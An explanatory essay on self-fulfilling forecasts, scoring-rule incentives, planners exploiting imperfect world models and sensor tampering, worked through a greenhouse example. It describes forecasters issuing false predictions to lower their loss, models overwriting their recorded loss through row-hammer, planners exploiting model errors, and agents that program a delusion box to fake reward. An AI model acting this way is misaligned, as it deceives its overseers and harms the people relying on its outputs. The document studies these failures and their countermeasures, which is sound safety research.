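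Small steps do not help when no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. No forecast can be right, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps are realistic because institutions often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. In Wisconsin's public schools, the likelihood that a pupil graduates jumps at the cutoff below which the school intervenes. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

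Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among several models. An online algorithm has no regret if its average loss, over time, comes close to that of the best single model picked in hindsight for the same data. They prove that a uniform mixture of all the models such an algorithm produces is approximately stable, however outcomes respond to the forecasts, and that the approximation improves as the average regret shrinks. The individual forecasts in a stable mixture can still be poor. In the example with the jump, a learner could forecast 0.5 half the time and slightly more than 0.5 the other half. Its average loss would be about 0.25, and no single forecast would have done better on the same outcomes. Yet each outcome would be certain once the forecast was issued, and every forecast would miss it by about one half.

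### A false forecast with a better score

So far the boiler forecaster has followed only the accuracy term. If it also followed the influence term, it would minimise its loss over the nights that its own forecasts produce. When the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0.

| Forecast | True probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
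|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast of zero is false, because the boiler still runs one night in five. This error adds 0.04 to the forecaster's loss, but the forecast also leads more of the staff to shut the boiler off, which makes the nights more predictable and lowers the loss by 0.08. On a frosty night the crop would suffer, and the forecaster's loss doesn't include that harm.

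Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2L_zε/γ of each other, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the boiler, this bound is 0.5, and the actual gap between the two forecasts is 0.4. Closeness in parameters does not guarantee a low loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a problem's only stable model can have the highest loss of any model when the loss includes each model's effect on the data. This happens in the boiler example if the true probability is changed to 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining then converges to a true forecast of 0.5 with a loss of 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are both false but have a loss of only 0.20.

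Changing the scoring rule does not remove the incentive to make a false forecast. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes, provided that the report can't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, 2022) examines forecasts that do affect the outcome. It calls a forecast a fixed point if it is still true after its own effects. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a response curve whose only fixed point is that probability, but on which some false forecast scores better. The curve's slope can even be below 1, so that a change in the forecast shifts the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

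The reason is visible in a general formula for these rules. The expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q can be written G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where G is a strictly convex function and g is its slope. Putting r(p) in place of q and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dp}S(p, r(p)) = g'(p)\,(r(p) - p) + r'(p)\,g(p)$$

The first term, accuracy, is zero when the forecast is true. The influence term usually isn't, so a forecaster at the true forecast can still gain by moving away from it. A stop-gradient deletes the influence term. As long as g′ is positive, only a true forecast then leaves the forecaster with nothing to gain by changing it. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed successor to the two forum posts, confirms that score-maximising reports generally do not reflect the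 forecaster's beliefs, while performative stability favours fixed points. Its supplementary proofs extend the formula to any number of outcomes.

Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues also explain the result with a betting market. A trader buys securities that each pay one dollar if a candidate wins, until the price matches her estimate of the candidate's chances. She now has a stake in the candidate winning. If buying one more share at a small loss would make a win more likely, the purchase can pay for itself by raising the value of the shares she already holds. She then keeps buying past her estimate, so the price no longer reflects her belief.

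The choice of scoring rule affects the size of the distortion. When the response curve is a straight line with a slope α of at most one half, the inaccuracy under the logarithmic rule is roughly α/5 in the paper's simulations. This would imply an error of about 0.1 for the boiler, whose slope is 0.5. Solving the example under that rule gives a best forecast of about 18% when the true probability is about 29%. Under squared error, the best forecast is zero when the true probability is 20%. The logarithmic rule gives a less extreme forecast because its penalty for forecasting zero is unlimited if the event happens.

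Other rules can make the worst error as small as the designer likes, but no rule removes it for every response curve. A rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence is by definition strictly proper, and every strictly proper rule fails for some response curve. Incentives for accurate forecasts are possible in the narrower setting of a decision market, where forecasts affect the world only through the choice of a known decision-maker. The greenhouse is not such a setting, because its staff read the screen and adjust the heating as they see fit.

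### When several forecasts would come true

The boiler had only one true forecast, so a stop-gradient led to it from any starting point. Other responses allow several. Suppose forecasts near 0 or 1 have a modest effect on the staff, but a forecast near one half tips their decision:

$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 0.05 + 0.5p & \text{if } p \le 0.4 \\ 0.25 + 2.25\,(p - 0.4) & \text{if } 0.4 < p < 0.6 \\ 0.4 + 0.5p & \text{if } p \ge 0.6 \end{cases}$$

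Forecasts of 0.1, 0.52 and 0.8 would all come true. Retraining from 0.50 gives roughly 0.475, 0.419, 0.292 and 0.196, and ends at 0.1. Retraining from 0.55 gives 0.588, 0.672 and 0.736, and ends at 0.8. A forecast of 0.52 satisfies the definition of performative stability, but the curve is so steep there that even a tiny error makes retraining move away from it.

If the nights are freezing, a forecast of 0.8 is harmless, but a forecast of 0.1 leaves the plants without heat nine nights in ten. The stop-gradient does not steer training toward either forecast. Two starting forecasts only five percentage points apart lead to opposite results, and in both cases the grower would find that the forecasts match the records.

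Without the stop-gradient, training would favour the wrong forecast here, because squared error is 0.09 at the true forecast of 0.1 and 0.16 at the true forecast of 0.8. Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues prove that a scoring rule which treats an event and its opposite alike always favours the more confident of two fixed points. A rule that treats them differently can favour one particular outcome. The strictly proper rule with G(p) = p², for example, gives a higher score to fixed points that make the event more likely, even when they make it less predictable.

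Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradients because the forecasts are true, which gives people better information for their decisions, and because nothing optimises the choice among fixed points. But they consider forecasts about things the system can't influence safer still. Their case for the stop-gradient is strongest where there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or where a fixed point picked at random would probably be safe. A grower could create a single safe fixed point by telling staff to heat by the thermometer whatever the screen shows, which flattens the response curve.

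A predictor can also reach a fixed point when its learning algorithm doesn't search for one, because its repeated interaction with what it predicts can act as the search. In the discussion below *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John_Maxwell's forum post about an imaginary prediction machine, Demski describes a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. The first predictions make the person slightly more regular. The machine learns the regularities, especially those that work well as suggestions, and the person becomes more regular still.

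Another commenter on that post, Lukas Finnveden, argues that training would favour a model that could work out the effects of its own forecasts and find fixed points, because its predictions would then come true. He expects this only if, during training, the model's forecasts affect the data it is scored on. A model that is trained on data it can't affect, and then frozen, probably would not learn to do this.

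A forecasting procedure can also produce a self-fulfilling prediction even if nothing in its training favours one. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a hypothetical machine that drafts many possible futures and discards the implausible ones. Suppose these futures contain a second predictor with an excellent record, and an important person who will act on its forecast. The machine will discard drafts in which the forecast turns out wrong, because they look implausible, and keep those in which acting on the forecast makes it true. This can happen even if the machine has no model of itself, as long as it treats some other predictor as reliable. John_Maxwell suggests asking for forecasts of a world in which people ignore the forecast, which is related to proposals for counterfactual oracles.

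### Settled outcomes and the intended loss

A predictor can't influence an outcome that has already happened. Steven Byrnes (2021) bases his first safeguard in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* on this fact, and calls the method postdictive learning. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to guess the next word of texts that people had mostly written years earlier. The model couldn't see the word it was guessing, but the word was already fixed, so no guess could change it. Byrnes contrasts this with a passenger who predicts at 8:00 that the train will be early, finds at 9:15 that it was late, and then works out how the reasoning at 8:00 should have gone. The passenger's forecast came before the outcome and could in principle have affected it.

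A separated agent's nightly update is postdictive. Gradient descent adjusts the model after the day's temperatures have been recorded, and nobody sees the revised forecasts for that day. The model still becomes useful for prediction, because a model that fits past nights well will usually fit the next one too. But the data are fixed only within each update, so over many nights the agent can still reach any of the stable points that retraining reaches.

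Byrnes adds that value estimates usually lack this protection. In temporal-difference learning, a common way to train them, the agent estimates the value of a situation, acts on the estimate while the outcome is still open, and later corrects it using what happened. So even if a separated agent trains its world model on settled records, its evaluator may still have an incentive to influence its own targets.

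His second safeguard is to compute gradients by backpropagation, which works out symbolically how each parameter affects the loss. Suppose f is the loss the programmer wrote and F is the number the computer physically ends up with. These are normally equal, but some memory chips have a fault called row-hammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in neighboring rows. A model whose calculations happened to trigger this fault could overwrite its recorded loss, lowering F while f stayed the same.

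Backpropagation differentiates f, which includes only the operations in the intended program and not flipped bits, so the gradient does not push the model towards triggering the fault more often. A model might still come to trigger the fault by chance, but Byrnes argues that training would then be as likely to remove this behavior as to keep it. Trial and error, by contrast, compares values of F, as does numerical differentiation, which changes each parameter slightly and runs the program again. Both would favor changes that trigger the fault more often, because the fault lowers the recorded loss. A corrupted memory could also spoil the gradients themselves, so Byrnes claims an improvement and not a complete solution.

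The staff's reactions are also outside the program, so backpropagation on recorded outcomes does not account for them, but trial and error does. Suppose the boiler forecaster showed 0.4 for many nights and then 0.3 for many more. The average loss would be 0.24 in the first run and 0.23 in the second, so a procedure that kept whichever forecast scored better would move the forecast towards zero. Treutlein and Hudson identify several standard methods with this effect. Policy gradients use samples to estimate how the expected score depends on the forecast, and those samples include the response. A learned table of the average score for each forecast would also peak at the performative optimum. Even if every forecaster uses a stop-gradient, a search over learning algorithms that keeps the one with the lowest accumulated loss can reintroduce the influence term.

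Byrnes is generally optimistic that a world model trained only on prediction error can avoid dangerous behaviour, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. He says that proving the world model safe would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing the same for the agent that contains it, which he expects to be dangerously misaligned by default.

### Acting on a model's guesses in secret

Byrnes describes a case in which a model trained only on prediction error still comes to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The model learns to predict a stream of share prices, and some people secretly read its predictions. When it repeatedly predicts that a price will rise, they conclude that the share is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falling prices.

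Suppose that without the secret readers, every share would rise on half of all days, and that their purchases raise the figure to 90%. The model's predictions of a rise are then right 90% of the time, and its predictions of a fall only half the time. Training on these errors gradually teaches it to predict that every share will rise. It is then right 90% of the time, although it has learned nothing about which shares are worth buying. This requires no influence term, because the readers create a response curve and ordinary error correction moves the model along it to a stable point. Byrnes can't think of a catastrophe from this that doesn't sound far-fetched, but he thinks it is probably dangerous and almost certainly not what anyone wants.

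Byrnes sees three ways to avoid the drift. People can leave the model alone while it learns, then turn learning off permanently before they inspect it. They can read its predictions but make sure that nothing they do as a result gets back into its data. Or they can give the model a record of what they read and did, so that it can learn that prices rise when people buy on its predictions, not just that prices rise whenever it predicts they will. He warns that the model could still get this wrong, especially early in training.

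Model-based agents normally follow the last of these options, because the planner acts on the model's forecasts and the model takes the planner's actions as inputs. The greenhouse screen is an exception if nobody logs what it displayed or when the staff changed the heating by hand. Logging both would let the model learn how the boiler responds to each displayed figure. The figure would then be another of the agent's actions, and somebody would have to decide how the agent chooses it. A planner that chose it to raise its own reward could display a false forecast whenever the staff's reaction would raise that reward enough, even if the world model were perfectly accurate.

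## When planning seeks out the model's errors

If the grower switches off the screen, the forecast loop ends because nobody can see the forecasts and react to them. The search loop continues, even if the controller is perfectly separated, because the planner still ranks schedules by an imperfect model's forecasts.

### The size of the overestimate

The planner that chose among a thousand equally good schedules overrated its choice by a little more than three euros. That figure is the average size of the largest of a thousand independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one euro, so it depends on how many schedules the planner compares:

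| Schedules compared | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 10 | €1.5 |
| 100 | €2.5 |
| 1,000 | €3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | €4.9 |

The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of schedules. For n schedules it is at most √(2 ln n) euros, and going from a thousand schedules to a million raises it by only about €1.60.

Every schedule in this example is worth the same, so the error disappoints the grower but loses no money. Suppose instead that the true values also vary, independently of the errors and with the same standard deviation of one euro. Of a thousand schedules, the one with the highest forecast then appears about €4.60 better than average, and on average half of that advantage is real. The grower therefore still gains about €2.30 on average by searching an imperfect model.

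Real models tend to be worst in situations that their records rarely cover, and this changes the result. Suppose all thousand schedules are again worth the same, but 990 of them resemble past ones and have errors of about ten cents, while the other ten are unlike anything in the records and have errors of about a euro. The best-looking familiar schedule will seem some 32 cents too good. At least one of the ten strange schedules will beat that about 99% of the time. The planner therefore almost always picks from the 1% of schedules that the model predicts worst. (Planned behaviour that differs from the recorded behaviour is also one way for the i.i.d. assumption to fail.)

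### From one step to a whole plan

Each schedule so far had a single error. A real planner runs the model step by step and feeds every predicted state into the next prediction, so errors can build up. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far they can push a policy's predicted value away from its true value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version for rewards between 0 and 1:

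$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model. A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is the discount. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_T is the largest total difference between the true and predicted probabilities of the next state, and half of it, δ = ε_T/2, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states.

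The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears squared in the second term because the model can go wrong at any of those steps, and each mistake can affect the reward at every later step.

With a discount of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and no policy can be worth more than 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the bound on the error in a policy's predicted value is 99. A policy with a predicted value of 100 could therefore really be worth 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A planner needs to know how much worse the policy the model ranks highest is than the truly best one. That comparison involves two policies, each with its own error, so the bound doubles to 198 and rules out nothing.

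Part of this is the fault of the bound. The original proof adds a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and after 200 steps the total would be twice all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. At least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability agrees after t steps, which is 37% after a hundred. This gives

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

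and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general. With perfect reward predictions, the two versions compare as follows.

| Discount | Misplaced probability | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound, doubled for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
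| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.65 |

So for an error of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the grower can still learn something from the tight bound about a policy chosen in advance, but almost nothing about one that the planner picked. An error of half the range is also easy to produce. Suppose a working boiler earns 1 an hour and a wrecked one earns nothing. If a schedule has a 1% chance each hour of wrecking the boiler for good, and the model puts that chance at zero, the model predicts a value of 100 when the schedule is worth about 50.

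The lemma requires the error to stay below δ in every situation and for every action, which can rarely be checked for a learned model. A test on held-out records measures only the average error in situations like the recorded ones, so a model can score 0.01 on the test and still be badly wrong about opening the vents at dawn. A planner that searches widely is likely to find such errors.

### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

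*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies. With J_T(π) for the value of policy π under the true dynamics T, and J_T′(π) for its value under the model T′, this means that the set of available policies contains some π and π′ for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

According to the paper, "model exploitation" became a standard term after a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, although control researchers wrote about exploiting a model's uncertainty as early as 1996.

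Under the main theorem, every model is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless the model is trivial or equivalent to the truth. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent model ranks all policies in their true order. An open subset here means some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. The controller's policies include an open subset if it can open the vents with a probability of 0.30, 0.31 or anything in between, and can vary its other choices in the same way.

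A numerical example shows why. Suppose that, near the current policy, profit actually rises by €3 for each extra minute of venting and by €1 for each extra degree of heating. The model estimates these effects at €3 and €2, so it has the right direction for both and the exact value for venting. For a plan that vents for one minute less and heats by two degrees more, the model predicts a gain of €1 (−3 + 4), but the grower loses €1 (−3 + 2).

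The proof generalises this by comparing the gradients of the true value and the model's value at each policy, meaning the directions in which they rise fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, including exactly opposite ones, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies on either side of that change form an exploiting pair. The open set can avoid having such a pair only if the gradients point the same way throughout it. But in a world with finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the values of such a function on a small region determine it everywhere. The paper shows that if the gradients agree in direction on one small region, the two models must therefore rank all policies alike, which makes them equivalent.

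Considering only good policies does not help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

A designer might respond by limiting the planner to a short list of schedules. This can work for reward hacking, the corresponding problem with a wrong reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for any finite set of policies some reward function ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The 2026 paper adds a condition that their proof needed. They gradually move the true reward towards its negative and stop at the first tie between two policies, when the ranking has changed but no pair has reversed.

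A transition model cannot be negated, because probabilities cannot fall below zero, and a policy's value does not depend on it linearly. So the argument doesn't carry over, and a counterexample shows that the result doesn't either. Suppose the weather is either sunny or dull, and a greenhouse controller earns 1 for venting in sun or staying shut in dull weather. One policy always does the right thing, one always does the wrong thing and one always vents. Under any model of how the weather changes, always right beats always venting, which beats always wrong. Every model gives the same ranking, so no model gives a ranking that differs from the true one without reversing a pair.

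This counterexample is peculiar because none of its models can be exploited, so it disproves the guarantee without showing that finite sets are dangerous. The simulation lemma implies that a finite set is safe if the true values on it differ by more than twice the model's largest value error. The paper leaves open the general question of when a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unexploitable model exists, and suggests that it probably has no clean answer.

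Whenever an exploitable world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking under the true dynamics. But some errors in the reward function have no equivalent error in the dynamics.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a graded version. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better than the other by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε under the model.

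Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. With correct rewards, Lobel and Parr's tight bound limits the error in any policy's value to

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

Suppose the model is ε-exploitable through π and π′. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

$$\big[J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)\big]+\big[J_{T'}(\pi')-J_T(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon$$

Each bracket is the model's error on a single policy and cannot exceed B, so B must be greater than ε. Whenever B is at most ε, then, no such pair exists. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest horizon at which this holds:

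$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If a model misplaces 1% of the probability and its designer tolerates reversals worth one step's maximum reward, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11 steps. To plan over 100 steps with the same tolerance, the model could misplace only about 0.01%. The paper's rule of thumb, √(ε/δ), gives 10 steps in the first case. The formula for H holds for every policy set, and the paper proves it tight with a pair of two-state models in which a safe and a risky action swap places.

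These results don't establish that an exploited model does serious harm. The main theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that the planner will choose the worse one. Because the proof works with arbitrarily small changes to a policy, the loss it guarantees can also be arbitrarily small. In the paper's three-state illustrations, where no policy can be worth more than 10, one model is 0.3-exploitable and another is 2-exploitable. The safe horizon does take the size of the loss into account, but it is a worst-case limit. Beyond it, some pair of models is badly exploitable, but a particular pair may not be. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, and they measure loss in the designer's reward, so a small loss in reward could still be a large loss in something the reward leaves out. The paper describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to pose meaningful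 safety concerns.

### Countermeasures

The remedy suggested by the safe horizon is to plan fewer steps ahead. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how a world model's predictions changed over longer horizons in a driving simulator. They trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the model's internal state while the model was receiving observations, then applied the same classifier to states that the model had only imagined. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random case with an obstacle above one without, fell from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps, where 0.5 would be guessing. Since the classifier had not changed, the information must have been lost in the model's transitions. The planner avoided all 28 obstacles in the tests, but it used coordinates that it would not normally have. The study used a single training run.

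Short rollouts have a drawback in the greenhouse, where fruit takes weeks to develop. An agent that plans an hour ahead must estimate the value of everything after that hour, and if it learns this estimate, the planner can exploit errors in the estimate instead of errors in the world model. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) cites evidence of this in TD-MPC2, an agent that plans three steps ahead in a learned model and overestimates the value of what follows.

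A designer can reduce the errors themselves with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same records from different starting points. The models should agree where records are plentiful and differ where they are sparse. Averaging three models with fully independent errors would cut the overestimate in the thousand-schedule example from €3.20 to about €1.90. In practice, the models share their records and usually their design, and an error they all share doesn't shrink with averaging or show up as disagreement. *RENEW* describes disagreement as a reliable guide in small discrete worlds, where a predicted tile is either right or wrong, and a noisier one where the state is continuous.

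The ensemble's disagreement can be used to penalize uncertainty. *RENEW* describes three versions of this penalty. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted return where the ensemble disagrees, MOReL stops a rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers value estimates for unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty explicitly.

In the earlier example, a penalty of twice the typical error lowers the forecasts by 20 cents for the familiar schedules and by €2 for the ten strange ones. The planner then picks a strange schedule about 16% of the time instead of 99%. But the penalty also makes it more likely to miss a strange schedule that is better. If one of the ten really is worth a euro more than all the rest, the planner's chance of finding it falls from about one in three to one in eight. The calculation also assumes that the controller estimates its own errors accurately.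 If it underestimates them for some strange schedule, the penalty there is too small, and the search will tend to find that schedule.

Spieler and Behnke's results are mixed, as this would suggest. Their planner subtracts a penalty based on disagreement among several value estimates. When they removed the penalty from an agent built on BMPC, a successor of TD-MPC2, scores fell slightly on three of four tasks, by less than the variation between runs. On the fourth, pressing a button, success rose from 67% to 100%. When they added the penalty to ordinary TD-MPC2, performance fell in all three groups of tasks. The penalty seemed more useful while the agent was still training with their planner.

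Replanning at each step, as the planner in the tomato study did, limits how long an agent can follow a mistaken plan. Each new plan starts from a fresh observation, so errors in the predicted state have little time to build up. Replanning helps TD-MPC2, which averages 657 out of 1,000 on one set of simulated control tasks when it replans and 367 when it only follows its learned policy.

A fresh observation corrects the agent's estimate of its current state but leaves the model unchanged. If a frozen copy of the model wrongly predicts that venting at dawn will cause a jump in growth, it will predict the same jump the next evening, and the controller will open the vents again. Some first actions are also harmful on their own, such as opening the vents fully on a freezing night.

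Replanning also means more searching. TD-MPC2's standard planner makes 9,216 model evaluations at every step. Spieler and Behnke's planner makes only 15, starting from a few action sequences suggested by the learned policy and improving them by following the gradient. If overestimation from search were the main problem, the smaller search should score higher. It did with BMPC, raising the mean score by 20.5%, but with TD-MPC2's weaker policy it scored 433 on the control tasks where the standard planner scored 657. A wide search of a flawed model can still be better than a narrow search around a poor policy. With BMPC, though, a longer horizon or more rounds of optimisation sometimes lowered performance, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that inaccuracy in the model was the cause.

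### Asking people to repair the model

The methods described so far steer the planner away from bad predictions. *RENEW* tries to correct the predictions, using the fact that people can often spot an impossible event without knowing how to do the task. A grower who couldn't write equations for plant growth still knows that tomatoes don't grow a week's worth in ten minutes.

The method shows a judge two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model assigns to a transition σ, training treats the chance that the judge prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

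$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual answers more probable. The model therefore learns to give realistic transitions a higher probability. Asking about realism instead of success is essential. In one illustration, an agent in a maze reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while an honest route takes seven. A judge asked which attempt was better might well pick the first and so reinforce the error.

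Such answers carry little information. Models of small puzzle worlds trained from scratch needed around a million comparisons to reach an error comparable to that of models trained on a thousand recorded transitions. *RENEW* reduces the number of comparisons needed by starting from a trained model and requesting them mostly for situations where the predictions of a three-member ensemble differ. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in ten-by-ten mazes, against 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In twenty-by-twenty mazes the gain was smaller, from 87.9% to 94.9%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread comparisons made the model worse, apparently because training on them overwrote things it had already learned.

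In the experiments, however, a program that knew the true transitions stood in for people and answered every question correctly. On two continuous control tasks, with two candidates per question, the targeted method did worse than the even spread. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether a planner using the repaired model got more reward in the real environment. By the exploitability theorem, a maze model that is 97% accurate will generally still be exploitable, and the planner may find the other 3%. The method also targets glaring violations, so any judge would probably miss a growth forecast that is wrong by a plausible 5%.

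### Robots that practise in generated video

Some recent robot-training methods optimise policies heavily inside very large learned models. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. After learning from demonstrations, the policy trains in a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action, and a second model estimates whether the task succeeded.

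*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated video in which the arm grasps an object, while the same attempt fails on the real robot. Training that rewards the imagined success then reinforces the failing movement. *VLAW* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the generator's training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations and so make it over-optimistic. The generator also goes out of date, because an improving policy makes new kinds of mistakes that the generator's original data did not cover (*World-VLA-Loop*, 2026).

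Jiang and colleagues combine several precautions. Their generator, built on a video model with about five billion parameters, always takes the first real frame as input to limit drift. They start some rollouts near the critical moment of a task, often one where the policy has failed, so that the generator has fewer frames to generate before reaching it. Once during training, they run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the generator on the results. They compare their approach with WMPO, an earlier method that they say uses the generator largely as a drop-in simulator.

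| Average success rate | Before practice | WMPO | *WoVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks, after one demonstration | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Long simulated tasks only | 13.8% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Franka robot arm | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Piper robot arm | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, which is consistent with accumulating errors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploitation, because *WoVR* also has a larger and more accurate generator. Even *WoVR*'s generator drifts, with a standard measure of visual error roughly doubling between 128 and 512 frames. The robot figures rest on 30 attempts per task, and Jiang and colleagues say they have no formal account of how the generator's errors affect the policy.

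*HaWMPO* (2026) uses an uncertainty penalty. A separate model scores how unreliable each imagined rollout is, and training gives less weight to the unreliable ones. The method beat its baselines on the same family of simulated tasks. Its designers chose the warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, by hand and acknowledge that these may not catch every kind of error.

Practice in an imperfect generator can still beat the alternatives. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained one policy in a video model and another in a conventional software simulator, then tested both on real robots:

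| Task | Software simulator | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 40% | 78% |

The simulator even included replicas of the test scenes, which the video model's training tasks did not. The two policies trained on different rewards, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that errors in a software simulator can hurt a policy's performance more than errors in a model learned from real video.

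Both *World-Gymnast* and *VLAW* improve their generators by adding recordings of the policy's real attempts, including failures, to the training data. An online learner gets the same correction when it tries the dawn-and-dusk venting and sees no jump in growth. The correction works only if the recordings show the failure. If a failed grasp looks successful to the camera, it will go into the data as a success, and the retrained generator will predict that success with more confidence.

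## When actions distort the evidence the model learns from

A failed grasp can look like a success on camera by accident. Such errors become systematic when the agent's own actions can cause them and they earn reward. The grower's controller could cause such errors because one of its heating pipes runs past the only thermometer. Standard reinforcement learning theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the mechanism that provides rewards lies outside the agent's environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that, for a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward is part of that environment.

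### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a small program, d. The box runs this program on the observation oᵉ that the world produces, and the agent receives only the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first, d passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents, which weigh every computable world that fits their history and pick the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could do this. Any failure therefore comes from what the agents maximise, not from a lack of intelligence.

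A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever, even if it isn't certain that the box exists. If honest work earns an average reward of r̄, the agent starts using the box at the latest once it believes the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄). For an average reward of 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

A goal-seeking agent gets credit once for reaching its goal, and each step of delay halves that credit. Suppose it could grow a ripe crop in ten steps or use the box to fake the sight of one in three. It would then try to use the box even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that the box existed.

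The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on a world with prior probability ρ, because each error rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent needs about ten errors to conclude that it is in one of them. Learning the details of its particular world could take thousands more. The agent can avoid those errors by programming the box to show the same observation at every step, which is very easy to predict.

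A separated agent avoids this particular problem because no part of it chooses actions to make its predictions more accurate. Also rewarding the planner for correct forecasts would bring back the incentive to do so.

The knowledge-seeking agent does the opposite and looks for observations to which it assigned a low probability. The box can show the agent only what the agent programmed into it, so the agent learns more from the world. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers a version that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. It may suit a grower less well, because the most informative thing to do to a tomato plant often harms the plant.

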